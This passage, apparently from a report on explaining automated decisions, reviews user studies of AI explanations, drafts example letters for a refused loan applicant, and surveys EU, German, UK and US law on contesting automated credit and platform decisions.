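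Judgements of fairness depend partly on how researchers run the experiment. *"It's Reducing a Human Being to a Percentage"* (Binns, Van Kleek and colleagues, 2018) compared several styles of explanation for decisions such as loan refusals. The style affected how fair people thought the decisions were mainly when each person saw more than one style. A real applicant gets only one explanation, so studies in which people compare several may exaggerate how much the style matters to applicants.

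Researchers still rely heavily on self-reports. *Can AI Help Explain AI?* (2026) examines how explanations written by language models affect perceived understanding and perceived trust. Such results can help a lender choose a letter that its customers will like, but they don't show whether those customers could find an error in their records.

### An unfavourable court ruling

UCD Smurfit School's press release *People trust unfavourable AI-assisted court decisions* describes a study in which researchers at University College Dublin and Trinity College Dublin asked 859 UK adults to imagine that a court had ruled against them with the help of AI. The researchers told some participants how the AI worked, told others how it had reached its recommendation, and gave the rest no explanation. On a seven-point scale, confidence that the process was reliable averaged 2.82 without an explanation and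 4.22 with one. Emotional confidence in the process averaged 2.72 without an explanation and 3.60 with one. Intention to appeal averaged 5.26 among participants given no explanation, 4.46 among those told how the AI worked, and 4.33 among those told how it had reached its recommendation.

The researchers think the explanations built trust mainly by making people feel respected. Feeling respected accounted for 61 to 72 percent of the relationship between explanations and trust, although this doesn't prove that respect caused the trust. An explanation that makes people feel respected may be valuable even when it exposes no errors. *Procedural Justice and Judicial AI* distinguishes two reasons to let people contest rulings, which are to correct mistakes and to respect people's dignity. Someone who accepts a sound ruling also avoids a hopeless appeal.

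The explanations may instead have discouraged people from appealing without helping them judge whether the ruling was right. A general explanation of how the AI works contains nothing about the particular case, yet it reduced people's intention to appeal almost as much as an explanation of the recommendation did.

Suppose a court makes 1,000 unfavourable rulings, 100 of them wrong, and 60 percent of people appeal when they get no explanation. A reassuring explanation might lower the appeal rate to 45 percent for right and wrong rulings alike. An informative one might lower it to 40 percent for right rulings and raise it to 90 percent for wrong ones.

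| | No explanation | Reassuring explanation | Informative explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Appeals against 900 right rulings** | 540 | 405 | 360 |
| **Appeals against 100 wrong rulings** | 60 | 45 | 90 |
| **All appeals** | 600 | 450 | 450 |

Total appeals fall by a quarter in both cases, but 55 wrong rulings go unchallenged with the reassuring explanation and 10 with the informative one. The Dublin figures can't show which kind of explanation the participants received, but an experiment that gave some people a sound ruling and others a flawed one could. Until someone runs that experiment, a court shouldn't treat a drop in appeals as proof that its explanations work.

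The participants also had nothing at stake. Even those who received an explanation leaned slightly towards appealing, relative to the scale's midpoint of 4.

### Technical training

People who know about AI don't necessarily read explanations more critically. In *The Who in XAI* (2021), Ehsan, Passi and colleagues showed videos of three robots to 96 American students on an AI course and 83 Americans with no knowledge of AI or programming. The robots had to fetch food across a field of rolling boulders and a river of lava. All three made the same moves, but one gave reasons for them in plain English, one only announced them ("I will stand still"), and one displayed unlabelled numbers. The numbers were the values the robot's program gave each possible move, so they showed which move it rated highest but not why.

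Both groups put too much faith in the numbers. The students found the numbers harder to understand than the announcements but thought the robot that displayed numbers was more intelligent. Some expected the numbers to help them repair it. People without training sometimes took their own confusion as a sign of the robot's intelligence. One wrote, "Because I could not understand [its] output, I deemed it to be intelligent."

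The people without training also showed no clear preference between the reasons and the announcements when they ranked how understandable the robots were. They were reassured when a robot did what it said it would do, even though it never said why. Ehsan and colleagues cite earlier research in which explanations with no real content made people trust a system. A lender could therefore raise its applicants' trust with a chart they can't read, or with a sentence that only restates the refusal.

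The robot experiment measured people's impressions and didn't test whether they could predict the robot's next move. It also compared two extremes, and all the participants were 25 or younger.

Smaller differences between people may not matter much. *User Characteristics in Explainable AI* (2024) tested 149 people on a system that flags inappropriate online comments and explains why. Of the characteristics it examined, only age and the personality trait of openness affected how well people actually understood the system. This is a reason not to write a different letter for every personality type. But everyone in the study had to read comments and explanations on a screen, so the result may not hold for people who struggle to read.

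### Numeracy, literacy and culture

Some people judge the same risk differently depending on how it is written. In *Numeracy and Decision Making* (2006), the psychologist Ellen Peters and colleagues described a psychiatric patient's risk of violence either as 10 percent or as 10 out of every 100 similar patients. People who were less comfortable with numbers thought he was less dangerous when they read the percentage than when they read the count, while people who were good with numbers gave similar ratings either way. A lender can guard against this by writing "14 out of 100 people" instead of "14 percent".

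Rewording an explanation may not be enough for people with little formal training to understand it. Okolo, Agarwal and colleagues (2024), in *"If it is easy to understand, then it will have value"*, interviewed community health workers who provide basic care in rural India. The workers tried a design for an app that predicted jaundice in newborn babies and explained its predictions. They struggled to understand the explanations but strongly preferred to keep them, because they thought explanations would help them learn and make patients trust them more. A developer who had only asked whether the workers wanted explanations might have concluded that the explanations worked.

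Researchers have done few studies like this. *Cultural Bias in Explainable AI Research* (Peters and Carman, 2024) examined 206 user studies of AI explanations published between 2012 and 2022. In 99 of them, the researchers didn't report where the participants came from. In 87 of the other 107, all the participants came from Western, educated, industrialised, rich and democratic countries, which have about 12 percent of the world's population. In 63 of those 87, the researchers still drew conclusions about users or people in general.

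Peters and Carman think this matters because, in psychological experiments, Americans have tended to explain a person's behaviour by her character or beliefs, while people in countries such as India, South Korea and China have put more weight on her role or circumstances. Asked why a nurse helped a patient, one person might say that she is kind and another that it is her job. Most AI explanations follow the American pattern. A tutoring app's explanation might be that it "thinks" an exercise suits a pupil's level, rather than that the exercise suited most other pupils at that level.

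Peters and Carman acknowledge that nobody has tested whether people from different cultures respond differently to these two kinds of AI explanation. They also warn against stereotyping, since people within a country vary widely. Writing separate loan letters for customers from different cultures would therefore be premature. A lender could instead include both kinds of reason in every letter, by giving the model's estimate and the lending rule that the estimate triggered.

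### What legal experts found missing

Legal training doesn't make the usual explanations easy to use either. In *The explanation dialogues*, State, Bringas Colmenarejo and colleagues (2025) showed legal experts several explanations of a bank's automated credit decisions. Some used SHAP, and others described similar customers who had got a different result. The researchers collected nine questionnaires and interviewed six experts, and concluded that the explanations were hard to understand and lacked information. They couldn't say that any one method complied with EU data protection law. The experts' views on compliance depended largely on whether an explanation would help customers exercise their rights.

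The group is small, the researchers chose it for its expertise, and lawyers may want more detail than applicants do. Still, if these experts found the explanations difficult, most applicants would probably need help with them too.

As Górski complains, a technical explanation such as a SHAP chart doesn't justify the refusal. In *Start Using Justifications When Explaining AI Systems to Decision Subjects*, Kolarova and Schmude (2025) argue that a justification helps people judge whether the decision and the system are acceptable, and so choose the right way to contest them. Someone who thinks her record is wrong should complain to the lender, while someone who thinks the rule is discriminatory may need to go to a regulator. Kolarova and Schmude want justifications to give arguments that people can challenge.

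### When people prefer accuracy

Some people may not want an explanation if it makes the decision less accurate. In *Trading off accuracy and explainability in AI decision-making* (2021), van der Veer, Riste and colleagues report on two citizens' juries that considered this trade-off in Manchester and Coventry in February 2019. Each had 18 members, who broadly matched the English population in age, gender and education. Over five days they questioned expert witnesses, discussed four uses of AI and voted on which of three systems to use for each.

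| System | Stroke diagnosis | Kidney transplants | Recruitment | Criminal justice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Full explanation, less accurate than a human expert** | 0 | 1 | 7 | 15 |
| **Partial explanation, as accurate as an expert** | 5 | 2 | 20 | 13 |
| **No explanation, more accurate than an expert** | 31 | 33 | 9 | 8 |

In the medical cases, jurors thought mainly about saving lives and not wasting kidneys. One group compared a transplant to winning the lottery, where the winner doesn't need to know the order in which the balls came up. In the other cases, more jurors wanted people to be able to learn from a decision and improve their prospects, and humans to be able to find and correct bias.

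These reasons suggest that jurors valued an explanation when someone could use it. A rejected job applicant can use one when she next applies, but a stroke patient needs treatment immediately. The juries didn't consider loans, but by their reasoning loans would probably be closer to recruitment, since an applicant can reapply or complain.

Patients may care about explanations despite these votes. In *Accuracy and Explainability in Artificial Intelligence*, McGrath (2021) thinks the votes are better understood as ambivalence than as a clear preference for accuracy. Some of the jury's other answers fit this reading: 13 of the 36 jurors said it was at least fairly important for an individual to receive an explanation of a kidney decision, although 33 voted for the system that gave almost none. The organisers also made up the accuracy levels to give jurors a clear choice. If Rudin is right that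 interpretable models can often match the accuracy of opaque ones, many institutions won't have to choose between accuracy and explanation.

### One refusal, three readers

Since readers differ mainly in what they need to do, a lender could write for each role. Suppose the model estimates a 14 percent chance that the applicant will default, and the lender refuses anyone above 10 percent. Her record includes two missed card payments, which happened because her bank's computers failed. The lender might write to her:

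> We refused your loan. Of every 100 people with records like yours, we expect about 14 not to repay, and our limit is 10. The main reason is that your record shows missed card payments in March and April. Without them, we would have approved the loan. If the record is wrong, or you missed the payments for a reason outside your control, you can call us by 30 November, and someone who can change the decision will look at it again.

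The letter shows her which fact to check and gives her a chance to offer the excuse she has. It also includes a counterfactual, which may suit her. *Understanding Consumer Preferences for Explanations Generated by XAI Algorithms* (2021) found that people generally don't like counterfactual explanations, except after bad news such as a refused loan.

A debt adviser helping her needs to know what else would have worked:

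> The estimated default risk is 14 percent, above the limit of 10 percent. We reran the same version of the model with one change at a time. Without the missed payments, the estimate is 8 percent. With card use at 30 percent of the credit limit instead of 90, it is 11 percent. With $5,000 more income, it is 12 percent. The full record is attached. Reviewers may disregard payments missed because of a bank's error.

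The adviser can see that paying down the card would not have been enough, and that a letter from the bank could settle the matter. An auditor needs to know whether the same thing is happening to other people:

> Model version 4.2 made this decision. The inputs and the reruns are on file. Last year we refused 400 applicants mainly because of missed payments. Thirty asked for a review, and we reversed 18 of those refusals. Of 1,000 borrowers with estimates between 8 and 10 percent, 91 defaulted. Error rates by age, sex and district are attached.

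An auditor who reads this should ask about the 370 people who didn't request a review. Their cases may have been weaker than those of the 30 who did, but the lender reversed 60 percent of the refusals it reviewed, so it probably wrongly refused some of the others too. The separate error rates matter because a single accuracy figure can hide where a model fails. Ehsan and colleagues describe research at a company where business analysts read a model's accuracy score as an overall grade, while data scientists wanted to know which kinds of mistake it made.

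The documents differ in how much detail they give and what they include about other people, but they must all give the same decision, 10 percent limit, recorded facts and effect of removing the missed payments. Suppose the lender's letter told the applicant that her card balance was the problem, because that sounded easier to fix, while its file for the auditor named the missed payments. The letter would be false even if she found it clear. The adviser should be able to check every sentence of the applicant's letter against the longer version.

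The lender should also test the letter, perhaps by asking a sample of readers whether the applicant would have got the loan if she had paid down her card. The letter doesn't mention the card balance, so some may guess she would. If many do, the letter needs a sentence about the balance.

### Layers, dialogue and advisers

The lender could combine the first two documents, with a short letter on top and the details underneath for anyone who wants them. *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI) from a user perspective* (2022) counts extra information on demand as part of a complete explanation. But people may understand less when a summary comes first. In *A Comparative Study of Online Privacy Policies and Formats*, McDonald, Reeder and colleagues (2009) tested 749 internet users on ordinary privacy policies and on layered ones, which put a short summary before the full text. People answered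 questions faster with the layered policies but less accurately. Lenders should therefore assume that many people will read only the top layer, and put the main reason, the deadline and the phone number there.

Dialogue lets people ask about what the letter left out. *A multi-component framework for the analysis and design of explainable artificial intelligence* (2020) illustrates the need for it with a 1983 BBC interview in which a reporter asked the physicist Richard Feynman why magnets repel each other. Feynman said his answer would depend on what the reporter already knew, and each answer could raise a new question. The admissions experiment by Cheng and colleagues gives some support for dialogue, because people who could try out changes understood the algorithm best, although they took longer.

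Chatbots could make such questions easier to ask. Slack, Krishna and colleagues (2023) built TalkToModel, which turns a question in ordinary language into a calculation on the model and reports the result. In their evaluation, 73 percent of health workers said they would use it rather than a point-and-click tool. These were professionals stating a preference, so the finding doesn't show that refused applicants would understand more. Applicants would also need the calculation, because a chatbot that answered from the letter alone could make up a plausible reply about an applicant's card balance.

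The best evidence that an adviser can do more than answer questions comes from courts rather than AI. In *The Limits of Unbundled Legal Assistance* (2013), Greiner, Pattanayak and Hennessy studied Massachusetts tenants facing eviction. All of the tenants could get limited help, such as advice on filling in forms, and the researchers randomly offered some of them a lawyer who would take on the whole case. About two-thirds of those offered a lawyer kept their homes, compared with one-third of the others. The same researchers found no clear benefit from a similar offer in another Massachusetts court, so the result depends on the court, the lawyers or the cases they take.

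A debt adviser has less power over a lender than a lawyer has in court, but she can phone the bank, get the letter of apology and send it before the deadline. This help would matter most to people who can't do these things themselves. Pamuk warns that explanations can widen inequalities because some people understand them better than others. A lender that offers only a better letter may mostly help applicants who were already likely to complain.

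## What courts and regulators accept as an adequate explanation

The law also sets standards for what a lender must tell a refused applicant, but those standards don't always match what she needs. Most of the recent rulings come from the European Union, where the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) has governed automated decisions about people since 2018.

### A phone contract for ten euros

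In Austria, a mobile phone operator refused a woman a €10-a-month contract. It relied on an automated assessment by the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet that rated her as not creditworthy enough. Her attempt to find out why led to *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), the leading judgment of the Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) on what an explanation must contain.

The Austrian data protection authority ordered the agency to explain the logic of its assessment to CK, as she is known in the judgment. The agency went to court, arguing that it had a trade secret to protect. It had given CK a score and said that it weighted certain socio-demographic data about her equally. But the information it sent her showed a very good credit standing, which could not explain the refusal. A federal court found in her favour in 2019. The City of Vienna, which had to enforce that ruling, then decided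 that the agency had already told her enough, although it had added nothing since.

CK sued again, and a Vienna court asked an expert what the agency would have to disclose. The expert listed the data the agency had used, the mathematical formula, the value it gave CK for each factor, and the ranges within which different data receive the same value. The expert also wanted a list of the scores that the same rule had produced in the six months before and after CK's, so that she could check the agency's answer.

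The CJEU set a different standard under Article 15 of the GDPR, which entitles people to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in an automated decision. The court read this as a right to a concise and intelligible explanation of the procedure and principles that the company actually applied to the person's data. Neither a complex formula nor a detailed description of every step is enough, because most people could not understand the reasons for the decision from either. A company also can't use the complexity of its system as an excuse.

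Article 22 gives people the right to state their view of an automated decision and to contest it. The court reasoned that they can't do either properly without understanding why the company made the decision.

The court then suggested that, in a case like CK's, a national court could find it sufficiently transparent to tell her how far a change in her data would have led to a different result. This is a counterfactual explanation, such as "With one fewer unpaid bill, you would have got the contract." The court didn't make this a rule, and said only that a judge could accept it. It also doesn't fully fit the court's own reasoning, since a counterfactual that helps with recourse may be no use for contestation.

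Other parts of the GDPR fill some of that gap. The CJEU pointed out that people have a separate right to see their data and check that it is correct, which is the remedy Huang and Grote proposed for Aisha and her mortgage. The right extends to the credit profile a company has calculated, so Aisha could also find a ratio that the bank had miscalculated from correct figures.

The words "actually applied" rule out an explanation that merely sounds plausible. This requirement is hard for lenders with opaque models to meet, because common post-hoc explanations may not reveal how a model treats people.

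The CJEU rejected the agency's secrecy argument as a general rule. Austrian law normally denied people access to information if it would reveal a trade secret, but the CJEU held that a country can't decide this in advance for all cases. A company that wants to withhold information must show it to the regulator or a court, which weighs the interests in that case and decides how much the person may see. CK might therefore receive a short explanation that she can't check herself, while a judge checks it against the formula. This could work well for someone who couldn't understand the formula anyway, as long as the judge has help from someone who can.

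### When a score is itself the decision

Article 22 applies only to decisions based solely on automated processing that have legal or similarly significant effects. A credit agency could argue that it makes no decisions, because it only supplies a score and the bank decides.

The CJEU rejected that reply in *SCHUFA Holding (Scoring)* (C-634/21, December 2023). SCHUFA is Germany's largest credit bureau and, according to Mondaq's *The 2026 SCHUFA Score Reforms And Implications For Financial Services Firms*, holds data on more than 68 million people. A woman asked SCHUFA about her score after a lender refused her. SCHUFA told her the score and outlined its method but kept the weightings secret. According to *How much information needs to be provided to data subjects*, a summary by the law firm Arthur Cox, the court held that producing a score counts as an automated decision if someone else "draws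 strongly" on it when deciding whether to enter into, carry out or end a contract.

Without this rule, the applicant might have no way to get an explanation. The bank would have to give her one but wouldn't know how SCHUFA had reached the score, and SCHUFA wouldn't have to tell her.

The rule can also apply when a loan officer makes the final decision. If he has the formal authority to approve an applicant but nearly always follows the score, the score counts as the decision. The court didn't say how strongly a bank has to rely on a score for the rule to apply. A bank that refuses 98 of every 100 people below a certain score almost certainly meets the test, while one that refuses 60 of them after reading their files might not.

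### The four German cases

Four people in Germany challenged SCHUFA under these rules. Each had received a letter in 2023 that listed their stored data, the scores SCHUFA had sent to companies in the previous 12 months, and a risk rating for each type of data, such as past defaults or length of credit history. They thought the letters didn't explain enough, and the Higher Regional Court in Dresden agreed. According to ZDFheute's *BGH prüft Auskunftsanspruch*, the court held that people must be able to check a score for plausibility and mistakes, though they needn't be able to reproduce the mathematics.

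On 21 October 2026 Germany's Federal Court of Justice set aside the Dresden rulings. SCHUFA won all four appeals because the Dresden court had not established whether the scores had decisively influenced anyone's contract, and that court must now rehear the cases. But *SCHUFA loses blanket trade secret defence at Germany's top civil court* (Rijo, 2026) reports that the written reasons are much less favourable to SCHUFA than the outcome. Where a score was decisive, SCHUFA must explain how it rated each type of data and how it weighed those ratings against each other, and it can't refuse simply by calling its method a business secret. Reuters' *Schufa erzielt am BGH Teilerfolg über Auskunftspflicht* (2026) adds that the court found the 2023 letters inadequate.

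People need the weights as well as the ratings to judge whether a score makes sense. Suppose a letter rates a woman's past payments as very good and the length of her credit history as poor, and her score is low. She might assume her short history explains the low score. If she learns that past payments count for five times as much as length of history, she can see that something is missing from the explanation, and ask what it is.

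The court also made it easier to prove that a score was decisive. Berliner Zeitung's *Schufa-Urteil* (2026) explains that a person need only show that SCHUFA sent a company her score and that an unfavourable decision, such as a refused loan or tenancy, followed soon afterwards. The court then presumes that the score was decisive. Six higher regional courts had demanded more. Few applicants could have met a stricter test, because the bank holds the evidence of how it uses scores.

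Someone who has not been refused can't rely on the presumption. Martin Baumann, a lawyer at the privacy group noyb, told Berliner Morgenpost's *Schufa* that requiring people to show harm first gradually erodes the right. He has a point, since a person looking for a flat would want to find a mistake before a landlord sees her score. The court also doubted whether the right covers the "base score", which SCHUFA calculates only for consumers who ask about themselves.

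A new German law largely removes this obstacle from 20 November 2026. On request, credit bureaus will have to disclose every score they calculated in the past 12 months, the data behind it and the criteria that influenced it most. Reuters notes that people won't need to have been refused first, so the new duty will reach more people. However, a list of the most influential criteria could be less informative than the account of ratings and weights that the court described. Lawmakers also considered restricting what goes into a score. The draft included a blanket ban on using address data, which would protect people who would never think to ask for an explanation, but Bitkom (2026), an industry association, objected to it.

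In March 2026, SCHUFA introduced a simpler score, which awards points for 12 criteria instead of using about 250 pieces of data. According to Mondaq, consumers can recalculate it without statistical training. This is close to what Rudin recommends, but the change doesn't show whether the simpler score is as accurate. The old scores will remain in use until the end of 2028. An applicant who can recalculate her score may still not know why a bank refused her, because the bank chooses its own pass mark and probably considered her income, which SCHUFA has no information about. She also can't change one of the 12 criteria, her age.

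### What counts as human review

People can also ask for a human to intervene in an automated decision. In the largest recent penalty, the Dutch data protection authority fined Uber €824,990,000 in August 2026 over automated decisions in which, the regulator said, no human was involved. The official summary, EDPB's *Dutch DPA fines Uber EUR 824 990 000 for unlawful automated decision-making*, lists breaches of Article 22 and of the duty to inform people when a company collects their data.

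The case against Uber began with a complaint by 171 French drivers, according to IO+'s *Uber fined €825M* (2026). Uber's software suspended drivers whom it suspected of fraud, such as taking needless detours, and deactivated some whose customer ratings had fallen too low. The regulator found that no human took part in these decisions and that Uber didn't properly tell drivers that the decisions were automated. Drivers lost their income immediately and had little information to use if they wanted to object.

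Uber has appealed. It denies ever automating permanent deactivations and says that in 2021 only 126 drivers in Europe lost their accounts because of low ratings, Newsbeast's *Ολλανδία* reports. Nairametrics' *Uber hit with $966 million fine over automated driver suspensions* (2026) quotes the company as saying that it stopped the two practices in 2021 and 2022 and that people now review suspensions.

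Because the regulator found no human involvement, the fine doesn't show how much involvement is enough. Guidelines that EU data protection authorities adopted in 2018 require more than a token gesture. The reviewer must have the authority and competence to change the decision, and must consider all the relevant data. In 2023 the Amsterdam Court of Appeal applied a similar standard to other Uber drivers whom the company had deactivated for alleged fraud. Uber said that its staff had been involved, but the court found that their part was little more than symbolic.

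A loan officer who sees only a score would fail this standard, because he can't consider data he doesn't have. But if an officer sees the whole file, nobody can tell from his decisions alone whether he is reviewing it properly. If 95 percent of the model's refusals are correct, a careful officer will uphold nearly all of them, and so will one who never opens a file. The lender could find out by mixing 20 files that contain a known false record into the 200 he reviews. An officer who catches 18 of them is reviewing the files, even if he upholds every other refusal.

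Reviewing a case because somebody has found a specific problem is much easier to defend than having an officer second-guess every score. The bail judges considered every case and looked for exceptions themselves, and most of them made decisions worse by overruling their algorithm. Article 22 instead gives the affected person a legal right to ask for human review and supply new evidence. For example, the applicant whose bank's computers failed can send in the bank's letter of apology, which the model never saw.

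### How the rules compare

Several other laws could apply to a refused loan. The EU's Consumer Credit Directive of 2023 applies to lenders from 20 November 2026, and Article 86 of the EU's AI Act covers decisions made with certain high-risk systems. The UK replaced its version of the GDPR's Article 22 with new provisions in the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025. In the United States, the Equal Credit Opportunity Act has required lenders to give reasons for refusals since the 1970s.

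| Rule | When it applies | What the person learns | What she can then demand |
|---|---|---|---|
| **GDPR, Articles 15 and 22** | A significant decision is solely automated | The procedure and principles applied to her data | Human intervention, and a chance to contest |
| **Consumer Credit Directive, Article 18** | A credit assessment involves automated processing of personal data | How the lender assessed her, including the logic and risks of the processing | A review of the assessment and the decision |
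| **AI Act, Article 86** | A decision based on a high-risk system's output significantly affects her, in a way she considers harmful | The system's role and the main elements of the decision | Nothing more under this article |
| **UK 2025 Act** | A significant decision has no meaningful human involvement | Information about the decision | Human intervention, and a chance to contest |
| **US Equal Credit Opportunity Act** | A lender refuses credit or takes similar adverse action | The specific principal reasons | No review under this act |

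The Consumer Credit Directive suits the loan applicant best. It applies even when an officer makes the final decision with the model's help, so she needn't prove that he relied too heavily on the score. It also puts the duty to explain on the lender, which knows its pass mark and what else it considered. When the lender refuses her, it must tell her that it used automated processing, that she is entitled to a human assessment, and how to contest the refusal.

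Its main purpose is to let people contest decisions, and a poor explanation could still prevent that. A lender might write that it compares applicants with past customers and that the method sometimes misjudges unusual cases. This describes the logic and a risk but leaves out her missed payments, so she might not think to send the bank's letter. If courts read the directive as the CJEU read the GDPR, they will probably reject such an explanation, because she couldn't understand from it why the lender refused her.

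Article 86 of the AI Act also covers decisions in which a human takes part, and most credit scoring is on the Act's list of high-risk uses. It is less clear whether anyone can use the article yet. Amendments adopted in 2026 postponed the requirements for listed high-risk systems from 2 August 2026, the Act's general starting date, to 2 December 2027. Article 86 is outside the postponed chapter, so on its face it already applies. But the provision that determines which systems are high-risk is in that chapter, so a lender could argue that no system will count as high-risk until December 2027. It is uncertain how a court would respond. The article also does not apply where other EU law already provides the same right, which will often be true of loans.

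Article 86 requires an account of the system's role, which the applicant needs to know whether to blame the score or the officer. The account can help her contest the decision and also judge whether it was justified, because she may learn how much power the institution has given to the system. But a lender could write that a model estimated her risk and that an officer treated the estimate as an important factor. That describes the role accurately, but it doesn't help with recourse unless the lender also gives the main elements of the decision in some detail.

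Article 22 of the GDPR forbids solely automated decisions with significant effects unless they are necessary for a contract, authorised by law or made with the person's explicit consent. The UK now generally allows them if the organisation offers the safeguards in the table, with tighter limits on decisions that use sensitive data such as health records. The UK Act defines a solely automated decision as one with no meaningful human involvement, and requires anyone judging this to consider how far the decision was reached through profiling. This makes it harder for a lender to avoid the rules by having an officer approve whatever the score implies.

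The Act's duty to provide "information about" a decision is vague enough that a lender might tell an applicant only that it made the decision automatically. She can still request meaningful information about the logic behind the decision, because the UK kept its version of Article 15. UK courts may take the *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* judgment into account when they interpret that right, but it doesn't bind them.

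### Reasons without a review

American law entitles an applicant who is refused credit to the reasons, regardless of how automated the decision was. Congress wanted this requirement to discourage discrimination and to teach consumers how to improve their credit standing. Under Regulation B, which implements the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, the lender must name the principal reasons, and it isn't enough to say that the applicant failed to reach the qualifying score.

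The official commentary on Regulation B nevertheless allows notices that explain very little. A lender may write "length of residence" without adding that the period was too short. It must name a factor that counted against the applicant even if she can't see what that factor has to do with repaying a loan, but it needn't explain the connection. The commentary says more than four reasons are unlikely to help. It also lets lenders choose the reasons in different ways. For example, a lender can pick the factors on which she fell furthest below applicants at or just above the pass mark, or those on which she fell furthest below the average of all applicants. As with SHAP, the choice of comparison can change the reasons.

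If her notice lists "age of oldest account" and "number of recent enquiries", she may be able to guess that her oldest account is too new and that she has applied for credit too often. But she can't tell from it how far she was from approval, or whether waiting six months would be enough. The notice is also weak evidence of discrimination, because she can't see the reasons the lender gave other people.

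To make the notices more useful, the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, the federal regulator, told lenders in 2022 that they couldn't use a model that was too complex for them to give specific reasons for its decisions. In 2023 it told them that they couldn't tick the nearest item on a sample form if it wasn't the real reason. The Bureau withdrew both documents in May 2025, along with dozens of others. The act and Regulation B didn't change, so lenders with opaque models must still give specific and accurate reasons, but they now have less guidance on how specific to be.

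A refused applicant can correct false data under a separate law, the Fair Credit Reporting Act. If the lender used a credit report, it must tell her which bureau supplied it, and she can get a free copy and dispute mistakes. But if the data is accurate and the model's assessment of her is wrong, the lender doesn't have to reconsider her application.

Colorado has gone further than federal law. Its 2024 AI act would have required companies to assess and manage the risk that their systems discriminate, explain adverse decisions, and offer an appeal. Lawmakers delayed the act and in 2026 replaced it with SB 26-189, which drops most of those risk duties and relies mainly on notices, data correction and human review. Critics of individual explanations recommend nearly the opposite.

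An American notice to the applicant whose bank's computers failed might say "delinquent past or present credit obligations". This standard phrase could be enough to make her think of the bank's letter, but the lender would be free to ignore the letter when she sent it. In the EU, the Consumer Credit Directive will oblige the lender to review her case if she asks. The lender still has to write clearly enough for her to realise that the letter matters, and it could follow the wording of the rules without doing so, which is the kind of formal compliance that Górski criticises.
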